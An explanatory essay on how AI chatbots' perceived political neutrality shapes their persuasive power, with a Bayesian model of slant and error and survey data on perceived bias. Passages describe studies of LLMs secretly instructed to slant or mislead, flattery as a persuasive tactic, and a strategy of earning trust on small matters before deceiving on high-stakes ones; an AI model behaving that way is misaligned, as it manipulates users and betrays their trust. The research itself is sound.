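# AI as a source that seems neutral: how perceived neutrality affects persuasion, how it is lost, and whether it can return

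## What it means to trust a machine because it seems neutral

Perceived neutrality is the belief that a source of information takes no side, whether or not that is true. Many people believe this about AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, and they tend to rate AI as less biased than human sources. Psychologists, political scientists and philosophers study whether this belief gives chatbots influence over opinion, and how much of that influence lasts after users learn something that contradicts the belief.

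A voter who thinks that tax cuts pay for themselves might dismiss a correction from a spokesman for the party she votes against, since his party wants higher taxes and he would say the same whatever the figures were. She might still accept the same claim, in nearly the same words, from a chatbot. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports a survey experiment in which ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a large language model (LLM), tried to correct six economic misconceptions, including this one. Of the American respondents who were given no information about the chatbot's politics before the conversation, 34.4% had dropped their misconception entirely by the end.

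She may have believed the chatbot over the spokesman because she thought it had no stake in the answer. If so, news that the developer leans towards the spokesman's party could undo her new opinion. Or she may have been persuaded because she finally heard the whole argument, with figures and replies to her own objections, and a patient human economist would have persuaded her just as well. Then the same news should change little. Both accounts may be partly right, and the dispute is mostly about how much each one explains.

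### Authority and mere usefulness

A source has epistemic authority when people take its word as a reason to believe something without checking it themselves. In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, Linda Zagzebski (2014) defends a strict version of this idea, modeled on Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. According to her pre-emption thesis, the fact that an authority believes something replaces a person's other reasons on the matter rather than adding to them. Baril, in a review of Zagzebski's book *Epistemic Authority*, identifies a companion condition called content-independence, which means that if the authority had believed the opposite, the follower would have had reason to believe the opposite too.

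Suppose a reader has two reasons for her view of tax cuts, a newspaper column and her memory of a boom that followed a tax cut. If she finds the chatbot merely useful, she weighs its answer along with these reasons, and they may still outweigh it. If she treats it as an authority in Zagzebski's sense, she sets both reasons aside and relies on its answer. This can be rational, because when a source is right more often than she is, she will on the whole do worse by letting her own reasons overrule it.

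Philosophers dispute how far an authority's judgment should replace a person's own reasons. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) argues that wholesale replacement yields problematic results. Zagzebski herself reports a critic's doubt that anyone can set reasons aside in this way, and concedes that the psychology needs study. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, rejects such replacement for AI systems. Lange would have users treat an AI's output as one weighty reason among others, and withhold or revisit their deference when the question lies outside the domain in which the system has proved reliable, when evidence points to systematic bias or recurring errors, when a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or when the user has reasons the system plausibly did not consider. One of Lange's arguments is that if a system gives only a verdict, a user who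 drops her own reasons has nothing to put in their place. This argument applies better to a program that reads X-rays than to a chatbot, which gives reasons at length. *Experts or Authorities* (2024) goes further and denies that AI systems can have genuine expertise.

These arguments are about what people ought to do. Experiments on persuasion study how much people actually trust a source, whether or not it deserves that trust. Few of them could show whether a reader has discarded her own reasons or merely given the source more weight.

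Zagzebski allows that an inanimate object such as a GPS system can be authoritative, but thinks that a person who tells us something has a stronger kind of authority because it involves trust between the two parties. Baril explains that relying on what a speaker says requires trusting that the speaker is sincere as well as accurate. Drivers don't wonder whether a GPS is sincere. A chatbot falls between the two cases because it talks like a person telling us something, but many users regard it as an instrument. Because it seems neutral to them, they can rely on it without asking whether it is sincere.

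### Being neutral and seeming neutral

How neutral a source seems can differ from how neutral it is. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) added hidden instructions to each message sent to GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, so that it answered as a liberal, as a conservative or without a political lean. They then had 299 Democrats and Republicans discuss policy with it. On a standard political questionnaire, the neutral version declined to take a stance on 76% of the questions, the conservative version on 6% and the liberal version on none, so the instructions had worked. Yet only 54% of the people who talked to the liberal or conservative version said afterwards that it was likely or definitely biased.

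The conversation transcripts suggest why. The slanted versions used much the same persuasion techniques as the neutral one, but the conservative version emphasised safety and veterans, while the liberal one emphasised equity and the vulnerable. Lange argues that AI systems keep a "veneer of objectivity" because they lack the markers, such as hesitation and visible self-doubt, by which people catch out a human expert. This seems right about slant, since an even-toned answer can leave out one side's best argument without any outward sign. It is too strong as a general claim about chatbots, which often hedge and contradict themselves.

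People also see bias where there is none. Partisans often find it in balanced news reports when they believe a journalist wrote them. Users can also see the same chatbot differently. Among DiGiuseppe and Robison's respondents who received no information about bias, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say that ChatGPT leaned against their party.

### Expertise and trustworthiness

In 1953 the psychologists Carl Hovland, Irving Janis and Harold Kelley divided a source's credibility into expertise and trustworthiness. *The Demise of Trust*, by Crano and Riffat, summarises expertise as the source's perceived capacity to produce valid information. Trustworthiness concerns whether the source wants to inform people or to persuade them for its own gain. A reader may doubt a spokesman who knows far more about tax revenue than she does, because she distrusts his motives. Neutrality is only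 one part of trustworthiness, because an open partisan can be honest, and people sometimes find a biased source on their own side more credible than an impartial one.

Birnbaum and Stegner (1979) compared expertise and bias to the slope and intercept of a line. If a source's report equals *a* + *b* × the truth, then *b* represents expertise, or how closely the reports follow the facts, and *a* represents bias, or the amount the source adds regardless of the facts. Their example is a used-car salesman, who knows cars but profits from high prices. Suppose he values a $10,000 car at $11,000 and a $5,000 car at $6,000. His slope is perfect, and a buyer who knows about the extra $1,000 can subtract it. A passer-by who guesses $7,500 for both cars has no bias on average but can't help the buyer tell them apart. A bias of known size therefore does limited harm, but a buyer who only suspects a bias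 doesn't know how much to subtract and may disregard the salesman's expertise as well.

Experimenters have trouble separating the effect of a source's apparent neutrality from the effect of its apparent knowledge. Classic studies compared famous or stereotypical sources, and *When Do Sources Persuade* (2022) points out that this often leaves it unclear what about the source mattered. The label "written by AI" has the same problem, because it may suggest both wide knowledge and the absence of a motive. A finding that the label makes a text more persuasive would therefore not, by itself, be evidence that neutrality persuades.

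### The machine heuristic and persuasion knowledge

Chaiken (1980) contrasted persuasion through heuristics, or simple rules of thumb, with persuasion through detailed thought about a message. The machine heuristic is the rule that machines are objective, accurate and free of motives. S. Shyam Sundar, the communication researcher behind the idea, told Project Information Literacy in an interview that people infer that a story chosen by a machine must have been chosen without ideology, and that this inference may not always be appropriate. A mechanical-looking interface should prompt the heuristic and a humanlike one should weaken it, so it is hard to predict how it applies to a chatbot, which is a machine that converses like a person. Yang and Sundar (2024), in *Machine heuristic*, built a seven-item scale for how strongly a person holds the rule, and found that it draws on ideas of machines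 as expert and fair, among others, so it involves both expertise and trustworthiness. Its effects are not dependable. *The effects of AI attribution source priming and story topic* (2025) cites earlier work on automated journalism in which readers preferred human authors, and other work in which authorship made little difference. According to Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel, in *The Effects of Source Credibility*, most theories of persuasion predict that credibility matters more when people lack the ability or motivation to think about a message. Those conditions fit a reader glancing at a labelled headline better than one typing replies over several rounds of conversation.

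With the spokesman, the reader drew instead on what Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, call persuasion knowledge: what people know about persuaders' goals and tactics, and about how to cope with them. The model grew out of consumer research, and Isaac and Calder (2025), in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, still describe persuasion knowledge in terms of marketers' tactics and what consumers assume marketers hope to gain by them. The model assumes that seller and buyer each have their own aims, and that the buyer has a working theory of how persuasion happens. Once she recognises persuasive intent, the aim of changing her mind, she can discount the claim, argue back, or go along with it because it suits her. But she can use this knowledge only if she sees that someone is trying to persuade her. She recognises the spokesman as a persuader at once,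 but she may see the chatbot's reply as only an answer to her question, even when the chatbot's developer or an advertiser has a large stake in what she concludes.

### Four outcomes

In an early study of a US Army orientation film, viewers who thought its purpose was propaganda changed their opinions less than those who thought it was meant to inform. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, noted that suspicious viewers may be harder to persuade in general. So they gave Yale students identical articles attributed to different sources. For example, some booklets attributed an article on atomic submarines to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and others attributed it to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*.

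In 14 of 16 comparisons, the students judged the same text less fair, or its conclusion less justified, when it was attributed to a distrusted source. They learned its facts about equally well, averaging 3.36 correct answers out of four on the quiz for trusted sources and 3.26 for distrusted ones. But trusted sources had more effect on their opinions. The share of cases in which opinions moved towards the article, minus the share in which they moved away, was 23.0% for trusted sources and 6.6% for distrusted ones.

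Research on AI should likewise distinguish at least four outcomes: seeing a source as unbiased, being willing to listen to it, changing one's mind, and returning to it with the next question. DiGiuseppe and Robison came close to measuring all four. They asked respondents where ChatGPT stood politically, analysed how much and how combatively people wrote to it, recorded agreement with the misconception before and after the conversation, and asked whether respondents would use AI again to challenge their opinions. The last question measured a stated intention, which is weaker evidence than an actual return.

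These outcomes can change independently. In Fisher and colleagues' experiment, people who recognised the slant shifted their views towards it about as much as people who missed it. However, the researchers could not randomise who noticed, and the groups were so small that the experiment could have missed a real difference. A user might also stop thinking of a chatbot as impartial but keep using it because it is quick.

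### How researchers measure a change of mind

An attitude shift is the difference between a person's stated view before and after a message. Fisher and colleagues used a seven-point scale, so a shift could range from −6 to +6. A shift means little without a comparison group. On topics that liberals usually support, their neutral model also moved both Democrats and Republicans in a liberal direction. Anyone who looked only at the liberal model would have blamed its slant for a change that the neutral model produced too.

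Because scales differ, researchers often divide a shift by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around their average. They compute it by squaring each score's distance from the average, averaging the squares and taking the square root. If five people answer 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the average is 3 and the standard deviation is about 1.4, so a shift of 0.7 points would be half a standard deviation.

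Among DiGiuseppe and Robison's respondents who received no information about bias, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4, or 83.6% of a standard deviation, which is a large shift for a short conversation. The implied standard deviation of about 1.4 points fits the spread of the changes in agreement. It is too large to be the spread of the starting answers, which could not exceed one point because the study took only people who began with at least moderate agreement, in the top half of the scale. Measured against the starting answers, the same shift would be 1.2 standard deviations or more. Two studies that both report effects in standard deviations may therefore be dividing by the spread of different quantities.

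Fisher and colleagues measured only immediate effects, which may not last. Hovland and Weiss questioned their students again four weeks later and found that distrust had faded, because the students tended to separate what they had read from who had supposedly written it.

### Three revelations

A revelation is new information that a source is slanted, error-prone or serving someone's interest. For chatbots, the main candidates are developer bias, error and commercial motive. A developer that builds a political slant into its system shifts every answer on that subject by the same amount in the same direction. Errors, including hallucinations (false statements that an AI system presents as fact), make answers less accurate without necessarily favouring anyone, so in principle they should damage a chatbot's reputation for expertise but not its reputation for neutrality. A commercial motive,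 such as payment from an advertiser, gives the user a reason to look for someone trying to persuade her, so she applies her persuasion knowledge, which is what she knows about persuaders' motives and tactics.

Lange's reasons for withdrawing deference include bias and error but not motive. Lange even writes, when explaining the appeal of deferring to AI, that such systems operate without social or economic pressures. This is true only if one ignores the company that trains the system and sells access to it. If a sponsor distorts the answers, a reliability test should eventually detect it. But users will often learn about the sponsor well before anyone has run that test, and must decide in the meantime how much of what the chatbot told them they should still believe.

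## A simple model of how neutrality gives a source influence and how it is lost

If a user doubts a chatbot's neutrality, how much she should still believe its answer depends on how likely the chatbot was to give that answer even if it were false. Bayes' theorem, the rule of probability theory for revising beliefs on new evidence, can be used to calculate this. Hahn, Harris and Corner apply the theorem to everyday arguments in *Argument Content and Argument Source* (2009). They measure the weight of evidence by its likelihood ratio, the probability of the evidence if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 leaves belief in the claim unchanged, and a higher ratio raises it.

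The calculation is easiest in odds. A reader who gives a claim a 30% chance has odds of 30 to 70, or 0.43. She multiplies these by the likelihood ratio to get her new odds, *x*, then converts them back to a probability with *x* / (1 + *x*).

### Building the model

The voter from the earlier example thinks that tax cuts pay for themselves. She gives H, the claim that they don't, a 30% chance of being true. A chatbot then asserts H. For her, this is a counter-attitudinal message, which is one that argues against what the reader already believes. She thinks the chatbot is neutral with probability *n*, and that a neutral chatbot gets such questions right with probability *a*. She assumes that a chatbot that isn't neutral leans towards the party that wants higher taxes and asserts H whether or not it is true.

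If H is true, the chatbot will assert it either because it is neutral and right (probability *na*) or because it is slanted (probability 1 − *n*). If H is false, it will assert H either because it is neutral and wrong, with probability *n*(1 − *a*), or again because it is slanted. The likelihood ratio of "it says H" is therefore

(*na* + 1 − *n*) / (*n*(1 − *a*) + 1 − *n*).

Suppose she puts both *n* and *a* at 0.9. The top line is 0.81 + 0.10 = 0.91, the bottom line is 0.09 + 0.10 = 0.19, and the ratio is 4.8. Her odds rise from 0.43 to 2.05, which puts her belief in H at about 67%. If she were certain that the chatbot was neutral, the ratio would be 9 and her belief would rise to 79%. A 10% suspicion of slant nearly halves the ratio, because slant then accounts for more than half of the cases in which the chatbot would wrongly assert H.

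If she thinks the chatbot has only a 50% chance of being neutral (*n* = 0.5), the ratio drops to 1.7 and her belief rises only to about 43%. If she keeps *n* at 0.9 but thinks a neutral chatbot is right only 70% of the time, the ratio is 2.0 and her belief rises to about 46%.

This is a variant of a model by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann. In the original model, as Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020) explain in *Formal models of source reliability*, a reliable source never errs, while an unreliable one gives a positive report with a fixed probability that doesn't depend on the truth. The slanted chatbot is an unreliable source with that probability set to 1, and the neutral chatbot in the voter's model can also make mistakes. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, derive the same kind of mixture from axioms that characterise Bayesian updating. They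 drop only the axiom that expresses complete trust in the stated information, and prove that a person who satisfies the rest must update as if the information were partly what the source claims and partly something else. The theorem doesn't specify what the "something else" is, so it is an assumption that the voter suspects a party line rather than carelessness or a sponsor.

### Slant and error do different damage

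If the chatbot instead denies H, the voter can rule out the slant she feared, because a slanted chatbot would never deny it. The likelihood ratio in favour of "not H" is *na* / [*n*(1 − *a*)], which simplifies to *a* / (1 − *a*) because *n* cancels. The table gives the results for a reader who starts at 30%.

| Reader's view of the chatbot | Ratio when it asserts H | Belief in H afterwards | Ratio when it denies H | Belief in H afterwards |
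|---|---|---|---|---|
| *n* = 0.9, *a* = 0.9 | 4.8 | 67% | 9 | 5% |
| *n* = 0.5, *a* = 0.9 | 1.7 | 43% | 9 | 5% |
| *n* = 0.9, *a* = 0.7 | 2.0 | 46% | 2.3 | 16% |

Error is a failure of ability and weakens everything the chatbot asserts, whereas a known slant is a failure of integrity and weakens only the claims on the favoured side. For example, a supporter of higher taxes who thinks H is 70% likely would drop to 21% if the chatbot denied H, whether she had thought the chatbot 90% or 50% likely to be neutral. People reason the same way when a politician concedes a point to the other party.

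The exact cancellation depends on assuming that a slanted source never denies H. If a slanted chatbot denied H one time in ten, whether or not H was true, the ratio for a denial at *n* = 0.5 would be 5 instead of 9. A denial would still be much stronger evidence than the chatbot's assertion of H.

In this model, distrust can reduce a source's influence to zero but can't reverse it, because the ratio is exactly 1 at *n* = 0. Merdes and colleagues compare Bovens and Hartmann's model with one by the philosopher Erik Olsson, in which a reader can also come to believe that a source is systematically wrong, and so become less confident of whatever it asserts. Olsson's assumption seems too strong for political slant, because a party spokesman repeats what suits the party, and some of that is true.

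### Losing neutrality without a revelation

The voter can lose trust in the AI when it makes a claim the voter doubts, even without a news story about the developer. Merdes and colleagues describe a reader, Anna, who sees an acquaintance endorse the claim that vaccines cause autism. Anna doubts the claim, so the endorsement should make her trust him less. If she had thought him very reliable, it should also make her find the claim somewhat more likely than before.

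The voter should do the same. She expects a neutral chatbot to assert H 34% of the time (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) and a slanted one to assert it always. When the chatbot asserts H, her confidence that it is neutral falls from 90% to 75%, even as her belief in H rises. Suppose she then asks about two more separate claims that suit the same party, each of which she also thinks is 30% likely to be true, and the chatbot asserts both. Her confidence in its neutrality falls to 26%. A supporter of the other party who thought each of the three claims was 70% likely to be true would still be 72% confident after the same answers.

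Both readers have followed the rules of probability, and all three answers may have been correct. Noor and Yang show more generally that incomplete trust produces a form of confirmation bias in this way. Experiments suggest that people reason roughly like this. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (2018), Collins, Hahn and colleagues found that people revise their estimate of a source's reliability according to how expected its claim is. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch found support for Bovens and Hartmann's account of how people make those revisions. An accurate chatbot can therefore come to look partisan to the side that hears unwelcome facts from it more often.

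*The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (2019) calls this a belief-based strategy and contrasts it with an outcome-based one, in which people find out later whether the source was right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer reasoning questions and then discuss some of them with an adviser, usually an LLM, which argued for an assigned answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the always-right adviser 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21%. Without this feedback, which people rarely get on political questions, they followed the always-right adviser 38% of the time and the always-wrong one 48%. Their own sense of what was plausible gave them almost no protection, perhaps because the researchers had picked questions that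 people find hard.

Jones and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that readers separate *n* and *a* as neatly as the model does. After several rounds of receiving feedback while using the always-wrong adviser, participants rated accidental error and deliberate instruction to mislead as about equally likely explanations (5.7 and 5.9 on a seven-point scale), although the researchers had instructed it to mislead. So people may take a run of errors as a sign of slant, or excuse slant as a run of errors.

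### Winning it back

Suppose a revelation has left the voter with odds of 1 to 9 that the chatbot is neutral. To return to 9 to 1, she needs evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 81. Suppose also that slant is visible in 5% of a slanted chatbot's answers and in none of a neutral one's. An answer with no visible slant is certain from a neutral chatbot and 95% likely from a slanted one, so each such answer multiplies her odds by only 1 / 0.95, or about 1.05. She needs about 86 of them in a row (ln 81 / −ln 0.95). If slant is visible in only 1% of a slanted chatbot's answers, she needs about 438.

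The larger number may be more realistic for subtle slant. If the chatbot slants 5% of its answers but she notices only one in five of those, she sees slant in 1% of its answers.

A reader can lose trust in far fewer answers than it takes to build it. If a neutral chatbot gives an answer that looks slanted 0.5% of the time, and a slanted chatbot does so 5% of the time, each such answer divides the odds that the chatbot is neutral by ten. Two of them lower a reader's confidence in its neutrality from 90% to about 8%. She would then need about 100 answers that don't look slanted to return to 90%.

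In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, Slovic (1993) argued that distrust lay behind many public conflicts over risk, and that technological and social changes were systematically destroying trust. Slovic's asymmetry principle holds that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. The evidence came from nuclear energy, where bad events changed people's stated trust much more than good ones did. In *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004) found the same pattern in a survey of 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food.

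The arithmetic above produces Slovic's asymmetry without assuming that people dwell on bad news. Both kinds of chatbot usually give clean answers, so readers learn little from one. They learn more from a slanted answer, which is rare from one kind and fairly common from the other. If this explanation is right, the asymmetry should reverse wherever good news is more informative. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) offers a partial test. Over 50 rounds, 200 people judged whether an AI had correctly counted coloured dots, based on the confidence it reported. A learning model was then fitted to their judgments. With an overconfident AI, people revised their baseline trust faster after it was wrong (a learning rate of 0.46, against 0.29 after it was right). With an underconfident AI, they revised it faster after it was right (0.51 against 0.14). These results are hard to reconcile with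 a general rule that bad news counts for more. But the participants were learning about accuracy, with instant feedback, and people may learn about an AI's motives differently.

For the voter, a statement against the suspected slant would be strong evidence that the chatbot is neutral. Suppose again that a slanted chatbot denies H one time in ten. If she is only 10% confident that the chatbot is neutral and it denies H, her confidence rises to 42%. She would need 37 ordinary clean answers to reach the same confidence.

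Prior trust matters too. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002), which reports two surveys on nuclear power and the food supply, finds that established trust persists in the face of new information to a degree that limits the asymmetry. This is consistent with the model, in which one slanted-looking answer lowers one reader's confidence in a chatbot's neutrality from 90% to 47%, but another's only from 99% to 91%.

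### Sources that behave well on purpose

All of this assumes that a slanted source shows its slant at a steady rate. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, modelled a person who must decide whether to trust someone whose motives are uncertain. People can show that they are reliable only by acting reliably, so even someone who plans to exploit the trust later benefits from giving accurate and valuable information for a long time. At some point such a person does best by using that trust to deceive, and a question with high stakes is the obvious occasion. *Dynamic Persuasion* (2026) describes a policy of this kind with two thresholds. The sender reports honestly until trust reaches the upper threshold, deceives until trust falls below the lower one, and then reports honestly again to rebuild trust.

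Clean answers on small matters are therefore weaker evidence than the count of 86 suggests. If a chatbot with an agenda slants only one in a thousand of its answers on recipes and spreadsheets, the voter would need about 4,400 clean answers of that kind to move from odds of 1:9 to 9:1. If it never slants them, no number would be enough. If it slants half of its answers on contested political questions, seven clean answers on those questions would be enough. Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, found that when the potential conflict of interest is large, the stakes in a repeated exchange of advice rise over the course of the relationship. Starting small limits what a reader can lose early on, but a patient adviser can wait until the stakes are higher before slanting its advice.

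Sobel's reasoning applies to a developer or sponsor that chooses when to interfere. It applies less well to an accidental slant from training data, which should show up on minor questions about as readily as on important ones. A user who can't tell which she faces has reason to give less weight to a good record on minor questions, but not to ignore it.

### Weighing a source and weighing its argument

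The model's main limit is that the voter hears only a verdict. Chatbots usually give reasons too, and a voter can judge some reasons on their merits without trusting the source. For example, if a government cuts a tax rate from 25% to 20%, taxed income must grow by a quarter before revenue returns to its old level. The voter can check this arithmetic, and it is true whether it comes from a neutral economist, a party spokesman or a chatbot with a sponsor.

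Suppose such an argument has a likelihood ratio of 3 for her, and the chatbot's word counts as separate evidence. With *n* and *a* both at 0.9, the argument and the chatbot's word together raise her belief from 30% to 86%. If *n* then falls to 0.5, she ends at 69%. When she had only the chatbot's word, the same fall in *n* lowered her final belief from 67% to 43%. If she considers only the argument, she ends at 56% whatever she thinks of the source. In this model, the dispute over why AI persuades is about how large the argument's ratio is relative to the ratio for the chatbot's word. The drop in persuasion that DiGiuseppe and Robison measured after a bias warning is evidence about this, though a suspicious reader may also judge the argument itself less generously.

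Much of what looks like argument still depends on trust, however. When a chatbot cites a figure for how much taxed income grew after past tax cuts, a voter who doesn't look it up has to rely on the chatbot's honesty and accuracy. Hahn and colleagues treat such cases as evidence reported by a source. Their two experiments found that the effects of content and source multiply, so a reliable source adds more to strong evidence than to weak evidence. A chatbot that persuades by citing statistics therefore also relies on its reputation, and could lose influence if that reputation suffers.

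Jones and colleagues found that conversations with an LLM persuaded people much more than a bare hint that named an answer. In their first experiment, the last question was one the participant had been unsure about. Even an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded 61% of participants on that question, against about 40% expected by chance, so something other than a good reputation was influencing them. But advisers were no more persuasive on that question when they argued for the truth than when they argued for a falsehood, so people were apparently not weighing the arguments well. Flattery, which relies on neither authority nor argument, was the tactic most closely associated with success.

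### What the evidence could show

If perceived neutrality is an important source of AI's influence, the model implies several things that experiments can check:

- News of a political slant should weaken the chatbot's claims on the favoured side and leave its claims against that side almost untouched. News of errors should weaken both.
- Such news should shrink persuasion towards zero without reversing it, unless people conclude that the chatbot is systematically wrong.
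- People who already thought the chatbot slanted should change little when someone tells them so.
- The loss should be greatest for bare verdicts, smaller for answers built on reported figures, and smallest for reasoning that readers can check themselves.
- Trust should return slowly with ordinary use, and faster after visible statements against the suspected slant or clean answers on contested questions.

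If AI persuades mainly by its arguments, the same text should persuade about equally well whoever people think wrote it. A warning about the source should have little effect, even on people who believe the warning, and improving the arguments should increase persuasion more than improving the source's reputation.

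## What surveys say about how neutral people think AI is

In the model, a user's reaction to news about a chatbot depends on *n*, her prior confidence that it is neutral. Pollsters have rarely measured anything like *n*. They usually ask whether AI is accurate or whether people trust it, but someone can answer no to both and still think it takes no side, so the wording of each question matters as much as the percentages.

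### Whether AI gets the facts right

The joint polling centre of the Associated Press and the research institute NORC interviewed 1,036 US adults between July 29 and August 10, 2026, for *State of the Facts 2026* (AP-NORC, 2026). Of these adults, 9% were extremely or very confident "that information from artificial intelligence, chatbots or search results, is reliable and factual", 41% were somewhat confident, and 49% were not very or not at all confident.

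AP-NORC had asked 1,019 adults an identically worded question for *State of the Facts 2024* (2024). Only 5% were extremely or very confident, while 64% had little or no confidence, a figure that Swenson and Sanders (2024) rounded to two-thirds in *Most Americans don’t trust AI, chatbots or search results*. The share with little or no confidence in AI's accuracy has since fallen to 49%, a much larger drop than the six points or so that sampling error could easily produce.

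The doubters whom Swenson and Sanders interviewed complained that AI was unreliable, not that it was slanted. A conservative businessman who drafted marketing emails with ChatGPT almost every day would not ask it about the election, because he didn't think that AI produces truth. A Democratic student had noticed that users can bully chatbots into giving the answers they want. That is a good reason not to rely on a chatbot, but it hardly suggests that chatbots favor one side, since they give in to everyone.

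Other questions in the 2026 AP-NORC poll come closer to measuring perceived neutrality. 39% of respondents said they would be extremely or very likely to consider information factual if it came from a non-partisan source, but only 9% said the same of information verified by "an AI bot or agent". Either people don't regard AI as non-partisan, or they think it makes too many mistakes for its non-partisanship to help, and the poll can't show which.

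AP-NORC also asked how often various kinds of information are based on facts:

| Source (2026) | Always or often | Sometimes | Rarely or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chat programs | 16% | 43% | 41% |
| AI-assisted search engines | 16% | 47% | 36% |
| Reporting from the media | 18% | 47% | 34% |
| Democratic Party's campaign messages | 12% | 40% | 47% |
| Republican Party's campaign messages | 12% | 34% | 53% |

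Chatbots rank near the news media and a little above either party, which fits the voter who believed a chatbot over a party spokesman. But the advantage is small and may be new. In 2024, 8% thought chatbots' results were always or often factual, compared with 27% for Kamala Harris's campaign messages and 18% for Donald Trump's, though the comparison is rough because people may judge a candidate more kindly than a party. When AP-NORC asked in 2026 how much people trusted information about the government from each of fifteen sources, chatbots came last, with 7% trusting them a great deal or quite a bit, compared with 15% for the president and 27% for public broadcasters.

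### Chatbots, politicians and the companies behind the chatbots

Global samples look much more favourable to AI. The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* draws on seven survey rounds with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. It reports that 58% of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives.

It is not clear what the 58% measures. The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI*, an earlier summary of the rounds held between March and August 2025, each with about 1,000 people, makes nearly the same claim about chatbots and representatives. But it bases this claim on a question about whether AI could make better decisions on people's behalf than their government representatives. If the 58% comes from that question, it concerns who should decide rather than whom to believe. People might prefer AI's decisions because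 they think it is neutral, but also because they think it is clever or because they despise their politicians.

The project's other trust question is a better measure of perceived neutrality because it is about motives, specifically how far people trust chatbots to act in their best interests. According to the index, 55% trust chatbots, and only family doctors and public research institutions rank higher. About 34% trust AI companies. Part of the 21-point gap probably comes from wording, since the question about companies was whether they will "do what is right", which is broader. Still, many people seem to trust a chatbot's intentions but distrust those of its maker, which decides how the chatbot behaves, and these people have the most to learn from a revelation about the company.

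### What people see in the answers themselves

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked Americans directly about slant in AI answers. They put 30 political questions, on topics such as school vouchers, tariffs and birthright citizenship, to 24 LLMs from eight companies. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), they then showed pairs of answers, without the models' names, to 10,007 Americans, who made 18 judgments each (180,126 in total). Grimmer told Fox Business that respondents said which answer was more biased, or that both or neither were, and then gave the direction of the bias.

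Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that respondents from both parties saw nearly all the models in the study as leaning left. On 18 of the 30 questions, people perceived almost every model's answer as left-leaning. Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats did. They saw it in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw it in those of seven. Respondents saw the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, about four times as much as in Google's. They rated OpenAI's o3 as leaning towards the Democrats on 27 topics and towards neither party on three. They rated one of Google's Gemini models as leaning towards the Democrats on six topics, towards the Republicans on three and towards neither on 21.

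On the death penalty, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba argued for abolition on the grounds of fairness and the value of life, and didn't mention victims' families or deterrence. Respondents saw this answer as left-leaning, though it contained no factual error. The researchers mostly chose questions like this one, where people can agree on the facts and still disagree about which values matter most. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether people would see slant in a correct answer to a factual question, such as whether tax cuts pay for themselves.

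These judgments probably also overstate what users notice, because the researchers asked people to look for bias and gave them a second answer for comparison. A user normally sees one answer and has little reason to check it for bias. In Fisher and colleagues' experiment, where people just talked to a chatbot, many missed its deliberate slant.

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall then instructed models to take a neutral stance. The new answers contained more words such as "balance", "complex" and "sides". Respondents found them less slanted and of higher quality, and were more likely to trust them. Perceived slant fell most clearly among Republicans, who also reported modestly more interest in using the models.

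This is evidence that seeming neutral increases trust, but the instruction changed the content of the answers as well as their apparent politics. The neutral answers presented both sides and expressed uncertainty, and people may have trusted them for being more complete or more modest in their claims. Trusting such an answer is also different from being persuaded by it. When asked about the death penalty, one of Google's models gave strong arguments from each side and concluded that the country had reached no consensus. A reader could trust that entire answer without finding a reason in it to change her mind.

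The researchers later repeated the exercise with major models released by the late summer of 2025. Hall reports in *AI’s Political Architecture* that every model except Gemini scored as noticeably left-leaning. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was the most left-leaning, although Musk had promised to make it politically neutral. Republicans, Democrats and independents all rated the quality of answers they considered unslanted much higher than that of slanted ones, even those slanted towards their own party. This seems to be evidence against the idea that people mostly want a chatbot that takes their side. But the same people rated both slant and quality, and some may have called an answer unslanted because they liked it.

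A *Washington Post* audit of chatbots' answers found actual slant in the same direction, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

### Party, bias and reputation

The best available figure for how many people believe AI is biased before anyone shows them a pair of answers comes from a May 2026 poll by the Rainey Center, an American policy organisation. *Voters are using AI to fact-check* reports that about half of voters believed AI tools are biased, and that 40% of that half, or roughly one voter in five, thought the bias was liberal. The others who believed AI tools are biased saw some other bias or weren't sure which way it ran.

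If these figures are right, perceived neutrality is far from universal, and AI may have little of it left to lose with a large part of the electorate. But it is easy to tell a pollster that "AI tools are biased", and someone who does may still take a particular answer about tax revenue at face value.

Republicans suspect AI of a liberal slant more than Democrats do. DiGiuseppe and Robison found this for ChatGPT, and Westwood, Grimmer and Hall found it for answers from unnamed models. Yet Republicans think better of the companies than Democrats do. In the Axios Harris Poll 100, an annual ranking of corporate reputations, OpenAI scored one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024. By 2026, Axios reports, the gap had grown to 12 points. The gap was one point for Anthropic, which had publicly fallen out with the Trump administration over safeguards on military and surveillance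 uses.

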